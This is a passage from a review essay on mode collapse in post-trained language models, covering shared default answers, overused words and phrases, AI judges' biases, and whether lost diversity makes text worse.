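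Some convergence remains after this adjustment. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. But those pairs came from a single model, so the excess supports the claim that models repeat themselves. The evidence that different models write alike is weaker, since the lower end of the 0.71 to 0.82 range is no higher than the typical score for two different ideas. The count of rivers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on embeddings. If four answers in five from 15 models contain a river, most of those models must mention rivers regularly.

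Whether this similarity is a fault depends on what people would write, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing an old human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but gave up because they suspected that a chatbot had written most of the submissions.

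In the October 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious on several of these points. The chart's caption now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still mentions two clusters. They say that pairs of answers to different prompts are only a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. They previously concluded that the remedy had to come from training, but now call training one part of a broader approach. They still report a pronounced Hivemind effect.

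Neither paper identifies the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on other models' output, neither of which involves human preferences. They say it is impossible to tell because the companies keep their training secret.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for answers that are easy to match exactly. It covered 44 models in July 2026 and 105 by October. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1.

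In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers about trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of those about tools and "rose" 92 per cent of those about flowers. When asked to pick any English word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to agree on the alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

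When Parikh repeated the requests without the one-word limit, "oak" was still the first tree named in 95 per cent of replies, so the limit didn't cause the similarity. The answers that changed were mainly those naming famous people. The favourite painter, for example, changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

#### Compared with people

The census also compares models with people, which the Hivemind study does not. Psychologists have long asked people to list examples of a category, and they publish how often each example comes first. In the 20 categories that matched, the most common answer averaged 69 per cent of answers among the models and 36 per cent among people. Only 31 per cent of people named oak as their first tree. Fourteen per cent of people named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers.

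Pooling eight answers from each model could exaggerate the difference, because each person gave only one. Parikh therefore gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The two groups had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories, so the models weren't just copying the most popular human choice.

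The human figures come from American students who listed as many examples as they could in about 2004. A wider population would probably vary more, so the gap may be larger than it looks. The census is solid evidence that models share default choices, but it covers single words for everyday categories, so it can't show whether they share a prose style.

#### Scoring each model

To see which models conform most, Parikh scored every answer by its surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

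$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{\text{count}(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Here count(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of their answers in the category, and *V* is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers about trees. They named ten different trees, and 760 of the answers were "oak". An answer of "oak" then scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's score is its average over all its answers.

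Scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from the large American companies averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese companies 1.59, while the six models that Parikh classes as "persona- and community-tuned" averaged 2.50. Parikh concludes that heavily post-trained assistants are the most conformist, although the models in these groups also differ in size and age. Much of the persona-tuned models' distinctiveness disappeared at a temperature of zero. One of them, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 to 0.94, so its most probable wording was as ordinary as other models', and its higher score came from sampling more widely around that wording.

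Two DeepSeek models give a closer comparison because both descend from the same base model, so later training must account for the difference between them. V3-0324 scored 1.61, and V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, scored 3.23. At a temperature of zero, the gap shrank by at least half. The later training made V3.2 less conventional, so post-training doesn't always push models towards the common answer.

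#### Where the shared answers come from

Shared pretraining data could make models agree simply because some words are more common than others. Parikh tested this with word counts from large collections of text. The models' favourite answer was also the answer most common in those texts in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. A program that picked among the models' answers in proportion to their frequency in the texts would choose the models' favourite 12 per cent of the time on average, whereas the models chose it 63 per cent of the time.

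Pretraining teaches models more than word counts, and much of their agreement about the most obvious answer in a category, such as trees, exists before post-training. Parikh looked at the probabilities that open base models gave to the half-dozen most popular answers in each category. In 56 to 68 per cent of categories, the base model ranked the answer most common among the other models first, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that percentage.

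SFT did make the models give that answer more often. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the change at SFT comes from the model learning to answer, because a base model often writes something else. The later changes are easier to interpret, and they are small. DPO raised the share by four to six points in the two Olmo models and lowered it by three in Tülu. Preference training therefore did little to make answers conform in these open models, which agrees with the finding that the largest loss of diversity came at SFT.

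The 32-billion-weight Olmo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14 per cent. DPO then reduced its share to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 per cent. Parikh searched the SFT data and found the word in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In some of them, a model had written the output of an imaginary random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

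This is the clearest sign in the census of a habit spreading from one model to another through training data, but it is only a correlation. The tool returned the word just 21 times, and the two smaller models in the table never produced it at any stage. Parikh suggests training a base model with and without these examples, which would show whether they cause a model to use this word.

### Overused words

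Readers complain less often about answers such as "serendipity" than about words that turn up whatever the answer is, most famously "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), the linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward examined 21 words that had become suspiciously common in scientific English. They judged human feedback a plausible cause but couldn't show it.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, and gave the first half of each to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Per million words, the base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times and "underscore" 4 times, while the chat model used them 51 and 125 times. The chat model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it also used 813 of these more than the original writers did.

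This largely rules out shared pretraining as the immediate source, since the base model learned from the same web text but overused the words less. It doesn't show that preference training is responsible, because the chat model had also been through SFT. Juzek and Ward reply that instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse of words. Olmo now provides one counterexample, since its overuse of "serendipity" began with SFT.

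#### Asking raters

In their second test, Juzek and Ward checked whether raters prefer text with the overused words. If they do, preference training could spread those words. Juzek and Ward had the chat model write many versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length, one version with many of the overused words and one with few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and asked them which version they preferred.

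Excluding careless participants left 4,039 choices. In 52.4 per cent of them, participants chose the version with more of the words. If this small preference is real, training could magnify it. Under the formula for the best policy, a 52.4 per cent majority with a β of 0.05 would make the preferred version about seven times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely before training.

But the evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 and each pair received well over a hundred. They also fitted a model that allows for this and report a highly significant result, but they tested whether the preference differs from zero per cent, when the relevant comparison is with 50. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only one and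 a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Whether readers preferred the wordier version depended on which words it contained. When it contained "nuanced", the most overused word in the study, it won only 46.6 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI. Raters in 2022 wouldn't have had that association, so the result doesn't show what they liked, but it does make it hard to attribute the overuse of "nuanced" to raters' taste.

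*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes an automated score for how much of a change in word use comes from preference learning. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* describes this score as a comparison of text from humans, base models and tuned models. Including human text helps to separate words that the chat model overuses from words that the base model underused. But to attribute a change to preference training specifically, researchers would also need a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

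### "Not X but Y"

Gwern's list of chatbot habits included pairing a negation with a statement, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) identifies this habit with a figure of speech Cicero used, in which a speaker corrects a phrase to strengthen it. Boggia argues that models learn the figure from promotional text on the web and that RLHF then rewards it because it sounds confident.

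Boggia's measurements give this limited support. In speeches, three Claude models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in speeches by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres at once, and the differences in the other five genres were too small to distinguish from chance. Boggia had no base model for comparison and accepts that RLHF's role is an inference.

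#### The Mandarin version

In a larger study, *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined the same construction in Mandarin. They collected 5,285 answers to Chinese prompts from GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen models. All five used the construction more than people did, 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely. The exact ratios are uncertain because the human text contained only 38 examples and was written for different prompts, but the models came from five companies and all differed from people in the same direction.

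Peng and colleagues also asked whether each use was needed, meaning that somebody might believe the idea it rejected. One model's answer denied that Lionel Messi's World Cup title meant only that he had finally won, which nobody had suggested. Of the models' 307 uses, 53 per cent were correct but unnecessary, and only 1 per cent were wrong. A third of the 33 human uses were unnecessary.

They then tested whether the systems that score answers favour the construction. They edited only the sentence in question, for example by changing "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". Where the correction was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77 per cent of the cases that weren't tied. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Two AI judges also preferred the original, one of them only slightly, and their preference was just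 as strong when the correction was unnecessary as when it was needed. One judge called the Messi sentence slightly odd logically but chose it because it read smoothly.

The matched sentences make this better evidence of a bias than the experiment with abstracts, although it concerns reward models and AI judges instead of people. A developer who used one of these three reward models would reward the habit, whatever the base model had learned. But nobody outside the companies knows which reward models they use.

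Peng and colleagues used open models to check what training does. The construction became more frequent with SFT in all five model families they tested, and rose again with DPO in the two families with a saved DPO version. In the preference data for those two, the chosen answers contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 15 per cent for Tülu 3 and 27 per cent for OLMo 2. This fits the critics' account, but ten of the 12 open models used the construction less than half as often per character as the commercial model that used it least, and also less often than people did. Training therefore raised the rate from almost nothing but did not reproduce the overuse that readers notice.

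#### "Rather than"

A study of a related English phrase found no such push. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers on language technology from 2019 and asked each model to write the paper. They then counted "rather than":

| Writer | Uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| The human authors | 0.11 |
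| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 |

GPT-4o is a post-trained chat model, but it used the phrase no more than people did. The phrase became common in later models from at least two companies, so neither ordinary web text nor post-training in general can explain it. The Tülu and Claude figures come from 45 source papers and the others from 200. The Tülu figures are also based on very few uses, because the model wrote short papers and most of them didn't contain the phrase.

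Zamaraeva and colleagues still suspect preference training. They report that raters in public preference data favour the construction, that open reward models score it higher, and that telling a model to be honest makes it use the phrase more. They conjecture that the phrase spreads because raters see one answer at a time. A phrase such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" makes a single answer look careful, and the rater doesn't see it repeated across many answers. Ratings, which fail to measure variety for the same reason, would then let the phrase become more common. Testing this would require the preference data behind the newer GPT and Claude models, which the companies don't publish.

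### People's own writing

The same researchers counted "rather than" in published papers. Its frequency rose more than sevenfold, from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.99 in 1,821 papers from 2026. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer over the same period, so the increase wasn't simply due to writers drawing more contrasts. When the Claude models wrote papers from 2026 abstracts, they used the phrase no more often than the published papers did.

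Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples without knowing the year and marked those that annoyed them. One marked 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses and the other 8.3 per cent, while both marked almost none from 2019. They seldom marked the same ones. A typical 2026 paper has about six uses, so they estimate that each of them would find at least one annoying use in roughly half of the papers. Both had expected the newer papers to be more irritating, and both admit that the task itself may have made them more sensitive.

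A count like this can't distinguish people who have picked up the habit from people who have pasted in a chatbot's paragraph. Boggia cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that a language model had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Speech is better evidence of a change in people themselves, and Juzek and Ward cite work by Yakura and colleagues that reports an influence on spoken language. Juzek and Ward also note that almost all the words chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so some of the rise would have happened anyway.

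Experiments with writers avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know who had help. Parikh cites two. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, people who got ideas from GPT-4 wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. The other, by Padmakumar and He, traced the loss of variety to a post-trained model. If that is right, post-training can make different writers' drafts more alike, but we still don't know whether SFT or training on human preferences is responsible.

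As chatbot text spreads, it will become harder to tell whether a habit comes from pretraining or preference training. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* points out that today's language becomes training data for later models. A base model trained on the web of 2026 will learn from thousands of papers full of "rather than", and may overuse the phrase before anyone has rated its answers. Comparing it with the finished chatbot would make the habit look like a product of pretraining, even if it began with the preference training of a model several generations earlier.

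## Whether less diversity means worse text

The critics' fifth premise is that text gets worse as models become less diverse. Defenders of post-training reply that much of a base model's variety is bad answers, so a model that stops giving them becomes both less diverse and better. Whether they are right depends on how much diversity is missing among the good answers, and on who reads them.

### One long answer in place of several

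Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make the case for the defence. They gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects and 50 open requests, many of them for advice. They sampled five answers to each, had GPT-4 rate them, and measured overlap as the share of word stems that two answers had in common. They also tried the base model with three worked examples in its prompt. These are the results for the disputed questions:

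| Model | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Words per answer | Overlap between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 base with worked examples | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 98 | 0.45 |

The chat model's answers overlapped with one another twice as much as the base model's, but they were also 11 times as long and far more helpful. Lake and colleagues argue that one chat answer combines points the base model makes only over several attempts. Most of what the chat answer leaves out is junk, and one of the base answers they print is just a block of computer data.

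In a test of this, GPT-4 judged how much of each of the base model's answers the chat model's answer already covered, and how helpful the base model's answer was. Base model answers with new content were mostly unhelpful, so the chat model had lost little of value. But if GPT-4 is biased toward conventional advice, it may have marked unusual suggestions as unhelpful.

Two rows of the table also fit the explanation poorly. GPT-3.5's answers were the most alike, though they were under a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, so answers can be alike without being comprehensive. And with worked examples, the base model achieved 70 per cent of the chat model's gain in helpfulness but only a third of its increase in overlap. On the open requests, the figures were 68 and 57 per cent. Some of the sameness therefore seems unnecessary for a helpful answer.

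Combining answers also works only for some requests. A reply about time management can include five people's tips, but a story can't include the other stories the model might have written.

### Counting only the good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only outputs that met a quality threshold towards diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. Each task specifies the program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program counts as good if it runs without errors and returns something, and two programs count as different if they give different results on the same test inputs. In its simplest form, "effective semantic diversity" is the number of different working programs divided by the number sampled.

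Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which four work and all four differ. Dividing the number of different working programs by the number written gives a score of 4/32, or 0.125. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 work, but these are of only eight kinds, so it scores 8/32, or 0.25. The user gets twice as many usable ideas from the tuned model, even though its working programs often repeat one another.

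Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models from the Llama and Tülu families. Preference-tuned models scored higher on effective diversity than SFT or base models. Their working programs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models, but they produced enough extra working programs to more than make up for the repetition.

For stories they used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score each story's quality *V* and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories *g* and *g′* is

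$$d(g,g')=V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

The preference-tuned models' stories were 2.4 standard deviations less diverse than the SFT models' when the quality terms were left out, but 1.5 standard deviations more diverse when they were included.

The reversal is largely due to the formula, which counts quality twice. A model whose stories have a quality of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.8 scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.13. If training doubles the quality but halves the dissimilarity, the score still doubles, to 0.26. The score is useful to someone who wants many usable drafts from a model that often fails, but it doesn't show whether competent stories have become more alike. Shypula and colleagues tested good outputs separately only for code.

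### Removed errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from the narrowing of correct answers in Olmo 3, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between only the correct ones. If diversity falls among all answers but not among the correct ones, training has removed errors, while a fall among the correct answers means training has narrowed their range.

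They report that real narrowing made up 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, which tests instructions with a checkable constraint, and 57 to 64 per cent on three sets of maths problems. On two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, it made up 38 per cent and under 10 per cent. Subtracting the paper's own averages gives somewhat different shares. The table does this for the base model and the finished Instruct model:

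| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Real narrowing by subtraction | Real narrowing as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all maths) |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

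Most of the differences are small and could come from how the researchers averaged over prompts or models. The MBPP figure is harder to explain. Subtraction gives 38 per cent as the share due to removed errors, so the paper may have swapped the two shares.

The HumanEval figure is the best evidence for the quality-control view, but it rests on very few answers. The comparison needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. On IFEval, the program checks only whether an answer meets the constraint, so dull or muddled answers can pass. Some of the apparent narrowing on IFEval may therefore come from removing poor answers that happened to pass.

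Even so, by either calculation, more than half of the lost diversity on four of the six tasks was among correct answers. Losing that diversity makes it less useful to combine several attempts. On the school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent, because its 16 answers were nearly the same. A single answer from Think was still more reliable than the base model's most common answer, so a user who asks once is better off with Think.

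A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model, with its written reasoning removed, and a model trained only with reinforcement learning on maths were each correct about 49 per cent of the time. The second model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

### What an AI judge can settle about stories

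Stories have no correct answers, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. It chose the stories of both finished models just over 97 per cent of the time. Over the same training, the stories' diversity in meaning fell by 63 per cent, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The researchers conclude that the models write better stories "at the cost of formulaic variation", but they treat GPT-4.1 mini's choices as supplementary context because AI models have known limitations in judging creative work.

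The base model was easy to beat, since base models often repeat themselves or drift from the request. After SFT, the Instruct version already won 93 per cent of its comparisons. DPO and reinforcement learning then cut the average distance between its stories by another 27 per cent, while the win rate rose by four points. The win rate had so little room to rise that it can't show whether the later stages improved the stories. Comparing the finished model's stories directly with the SFT model's would be a better test.

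According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), AI ratings agree well with people's when they rank whole systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. The 97 per cent figure compares systems, so its direction is probably right. The survey also describes a test in which three older chat models' ratings of fiction had almost no correlation with experts' ratings. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

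AI judges may also prefer the way chatbots write. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found little difference in quality between stories by people and stories by models, giving the models significantly higher marks on only two of 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge strongly favoured the models' stories, and on some dimensions it gave them all the same score, whichever model wrote them. A judge like that could easily prefer a finished chatbot's story to a base model's for its style alone.

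#### Human readers

Human judgments don't settle the question either, because expert and lay readers disagree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from creative writing programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7 per cent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62 per cent of the time. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. *The Reader is the Metric* cites a similar result from Porter and Machery, in which ordinary readers preferred AI-generated texts even to Shakespeare's.

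The reversal among experts counts against a simple version of the fifth premise. A model trained on one author's complete works presumably has a narrow range of voice, yet the experts liked its writing more. They seem to have objected to the particular voice that chat models share, and replacing it with another narrow voice largely removed the objection.

### Tasks where predictability is a fault

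In some tasks a predictable answer is a failure by definition, so no judge is needed. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts tested models on generating random numbers, where tuned models often answer 7, and on two games. The best strategy in both games, rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek where the model picks a hiding place each round, is to choose at random. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move.

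| Player | Rock paper scissors: wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide and seek: wins |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | −15 | 76% |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | −21 | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B after DPO | −34 | 35% |
| Tülu 3 70B, finished | −34 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −50 | 31% |

The base model did best in both games, and the same was true among the 8-billion-weight models. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie, as people tend to, while the base models didn't do this consistently. When generating random numbers, the 70-billion-weight models were further from an even distribution than the smaller ones.

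No human opponent can read a model's probabilities, and a chatbot that can run code could use a random-number generator to make the choice. But the games do show that post-training removes more than errors, because the tuned models had partly lost a useful ability that the base model had.

#### Imitating a population

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments, where a lack of variety is also a fault in itself. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether a model can imitate a population of people who think differently from one another. They asked 150 simulated people which colour goes with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and each answered twice.

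The two answers matter because variety can arise in two ways. Everyone might be equally unsure about the colour of obligation and pick at random, or each person might have a settled view that differs from other people's. In the first case, one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do. The measure for a word *w* is therefore the gap between the two kinds of difference, averaged over *S* people:

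$$d_w=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\big|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\big|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

ΔE is the perceived distance between two colours, measured first within one person's answers and then between people's. Real people averaged 15.8, and no model came close. Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of models, but only three pairs were complete in the colour task because two models gave too many invalid responses. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is statistically significant but tiny compared with the gap between models and people. Most of that gap must therefore have another cause. Giving each simulated person an age, a job and a home town did little to close it. In some conditions, the preference-trained Gemma model was more varied than its partner.

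A second task asked which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by 0.08 in the models, and a few models without preference training matched the human results. All the models had 7 billion weights. Four of the five pairs used AI feedback instead of human ratings, so the study provides little evidence about human taste as a cause.

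### Pleasant poems and original poems

West and Potts also compared four-line poems, which are closer to the writing that critics complain about. They took 15 poems on each of four subjects, five each from the base model, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the finished Tülu 3. Readers judged which of two poems was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred, with a separate set of comparisons for each question and 720 comparisons in all.

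| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's poem about coffee mentions adenosine and neurotransmitters and ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" Tülu's poem calls coffee "a soothing friend" and rhymes "air" with "care". Tülu's poem is competent and predictable, so it is a fair example of banal text.

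Readers' preferences had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). If raters in preference training have similar tastes, they give a developer no reason to preserve originality. The base model's poems typically ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15 for preference, though one won a contest.

Four contests is a very small sample, and each win reflects a single poem. The researchers also sampled until they had enough poems of the right length, so the base model's failures to write a poem didn't count against it. Originality also isn't the same as merit, since readers may call a poem original because it is odd. Still, the contests suggest that whether the fifth premise is true depends on the standard, since post-training made the poems more pleasant and less original, and most readers didn't mind.

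### Contested questions

On questions about values or politics, narrowing could remove whole viewpoints, which matters more than losing a few plots. Lake and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4 label answers to their disputed questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly gave one side, which could change between attempts. The chat model mostly gave both sides, and did so consistently.

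For someone who asks a question once, an answer that gives both sides is usually better than one that picks a side at random. Lake and colleagues describe the change as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers give different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer includes several views. They found no sign that post-training had suppressed particular viewpoints.

Their labels were coarse, though. A third position could disappear without changing the count, and so could the stronger arguments for either side. "Both" is also a poor answer to some questions, such as the one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The 2022 model that told Janus there was no one answer to "are bugs real?" likewise treated a question with a clear answer as open. And if the base model never learned a viewpoint, comparing it with its chat version won't show that the viewpoint is missing.

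On prompts about values and disputed subjects, the finished Olmo 3 models lost most of the base model's diversity, but GPT-4.1 mini chose their answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their diversity measures capture the statistical spread of answers and can't show which perspectives survived. A chatbot that gave ten nearly identical answers about assisted dying, each stating the religious objection fairly, would serve its users better than one that gave ten different answers and left the objection out every time, even though the second would score higher on diversity.

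Murthy and colleagues found that people's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals, a pattern the models mostly failed to reproduce. The researchers suggest, as speculation, that the reason is that developers target political subjects more heavily in preference training. But models without that training generally missed the pattern too, so the data give this explanation little support.

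A proper test would start from a list of the positions people hold on each question and check how often each one appears before and after every training stage. Dierking and colleagues' experiment with one-sided training shows that all the usual methods can make a viewpoint hard to obtain, but it can't show how often this happens in chatbots whose developers aimed for balance.

### Growing tired of a style

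Many people who dislike chatbot prose have read a lot of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten bases a theory of taste on this. It describes bad taste as the overuse of tricks that are easy to perform and please nearly everyone at first. Newcomers still enjoy these tricks, but people who have seen them many times find them irritating. The blog calls the "not X but Y" construction a great technique in moderation. It finds nothing wrong with one ornate sentence from an AI-written story except that the device grates when it appears every three sentences.

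The blog supports this with the essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*. Kenyan pupils preparing for the national primary school exam learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", because examiners rewarded both. Their prose now strikes some readers as machine-made. If so, those readers are reacting partly to what they have read before, and the same prose might have impressed them in 2015.

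If exposure is the whole explanation, the same chatbot paragraph can be good for someone new to chatbot text and banal for a heavy user. That would explain why lay judges like AI writing and experts often don't, though experts may also notice real flaws that others miss. It would also fit researchers' reactions to "rather than", which annoyed them in papers from 2026 but almost never in papers from 2019, although the phrase had also become more common within each paper.

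An essayist made this argument, and no experiment seems to have tested it. Researchers could ask people who have never used a chatbot to read 30 stories by one model in random order and rate each one, to see whether the ratings fall over time. A second group would do the same with 30 stories by a single human author, since any writer's habits may become tiresome. If the model's ratings start level with the author's but fall faster, the problem is repeated exposure, whereas if they start low, the stories are poor to begin with.

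The critics would be partly right under either result. A style that readers tire of quickly is a defect in a product people use every day, even if each sample is well written. The defect is a lack of diversity across prompts, so a single reader can notice it without ever asking the same question twice.

### One reader and a population

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a population of works. They write that AI help with ideas reliably raises novelty while lowering diversity.

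*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that in Doshi and Hauser's story-writing experiment, the least creative writers gained the most from the model's ideas, and writers tended to anchor on those ideas. It also cites a synthesis of such studies, which found that AI makes a group's work less varied when it supplies the ideas, but largely doesn't when people have the ideas and the AI refines them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which adding a human essay to a collection increased its diversity two to eight times as much as adding a GPT-4 essay did.

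In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), help from a shared AI agent improved individual work and saved effort, but the group's work as a whole became less diverse as more people adopted the agent. Each writer gets a better story and so has no reason to stop using the agent, while people who read all the stories find less variety among them.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that over a longer writing session, participants moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, though not all, of the diversity lost by writing with AI. Short experiments in which people take one suggestion and stop may therefore exaggerate the loss.

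Most of these studies compare writing with and without a chatbot, so they measure the effect of AI help in general and can't isolate the effect of post-training. Padmakumar and He came closer by also including a base model, and they traced the loss of diversity to the tuned model.

How much the loss of diversity across texts matters depends on whether anyone reads them together. Nobody reads many people's messages cancelling dinner side by side, and as Lambert points out on Interconnects, no human will ever read most of what AI agents write. But a magazine editor might read 300 submissions for one issue. If 200 of them are competent stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold, the editor has fewer distinct stories to choose from than when the submissions were worse.

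## Attempts to restore diversity, and what they show about the cause

Every remedy for mode collapse is based on a theory of its cause, such as that users ask for the wrong thing, that the training pairs favour the wrong answers, or that the KL penalty serves two purposes at once. If the remedy works, that is evidence for the theory, but often weak evidence. For example, rewarding a model for different answers will probably make its answers differ, whatever narrowed them. Success is stronger evidence when a rival theory predicts that the remedy will fail.

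### Asking for several answers at once

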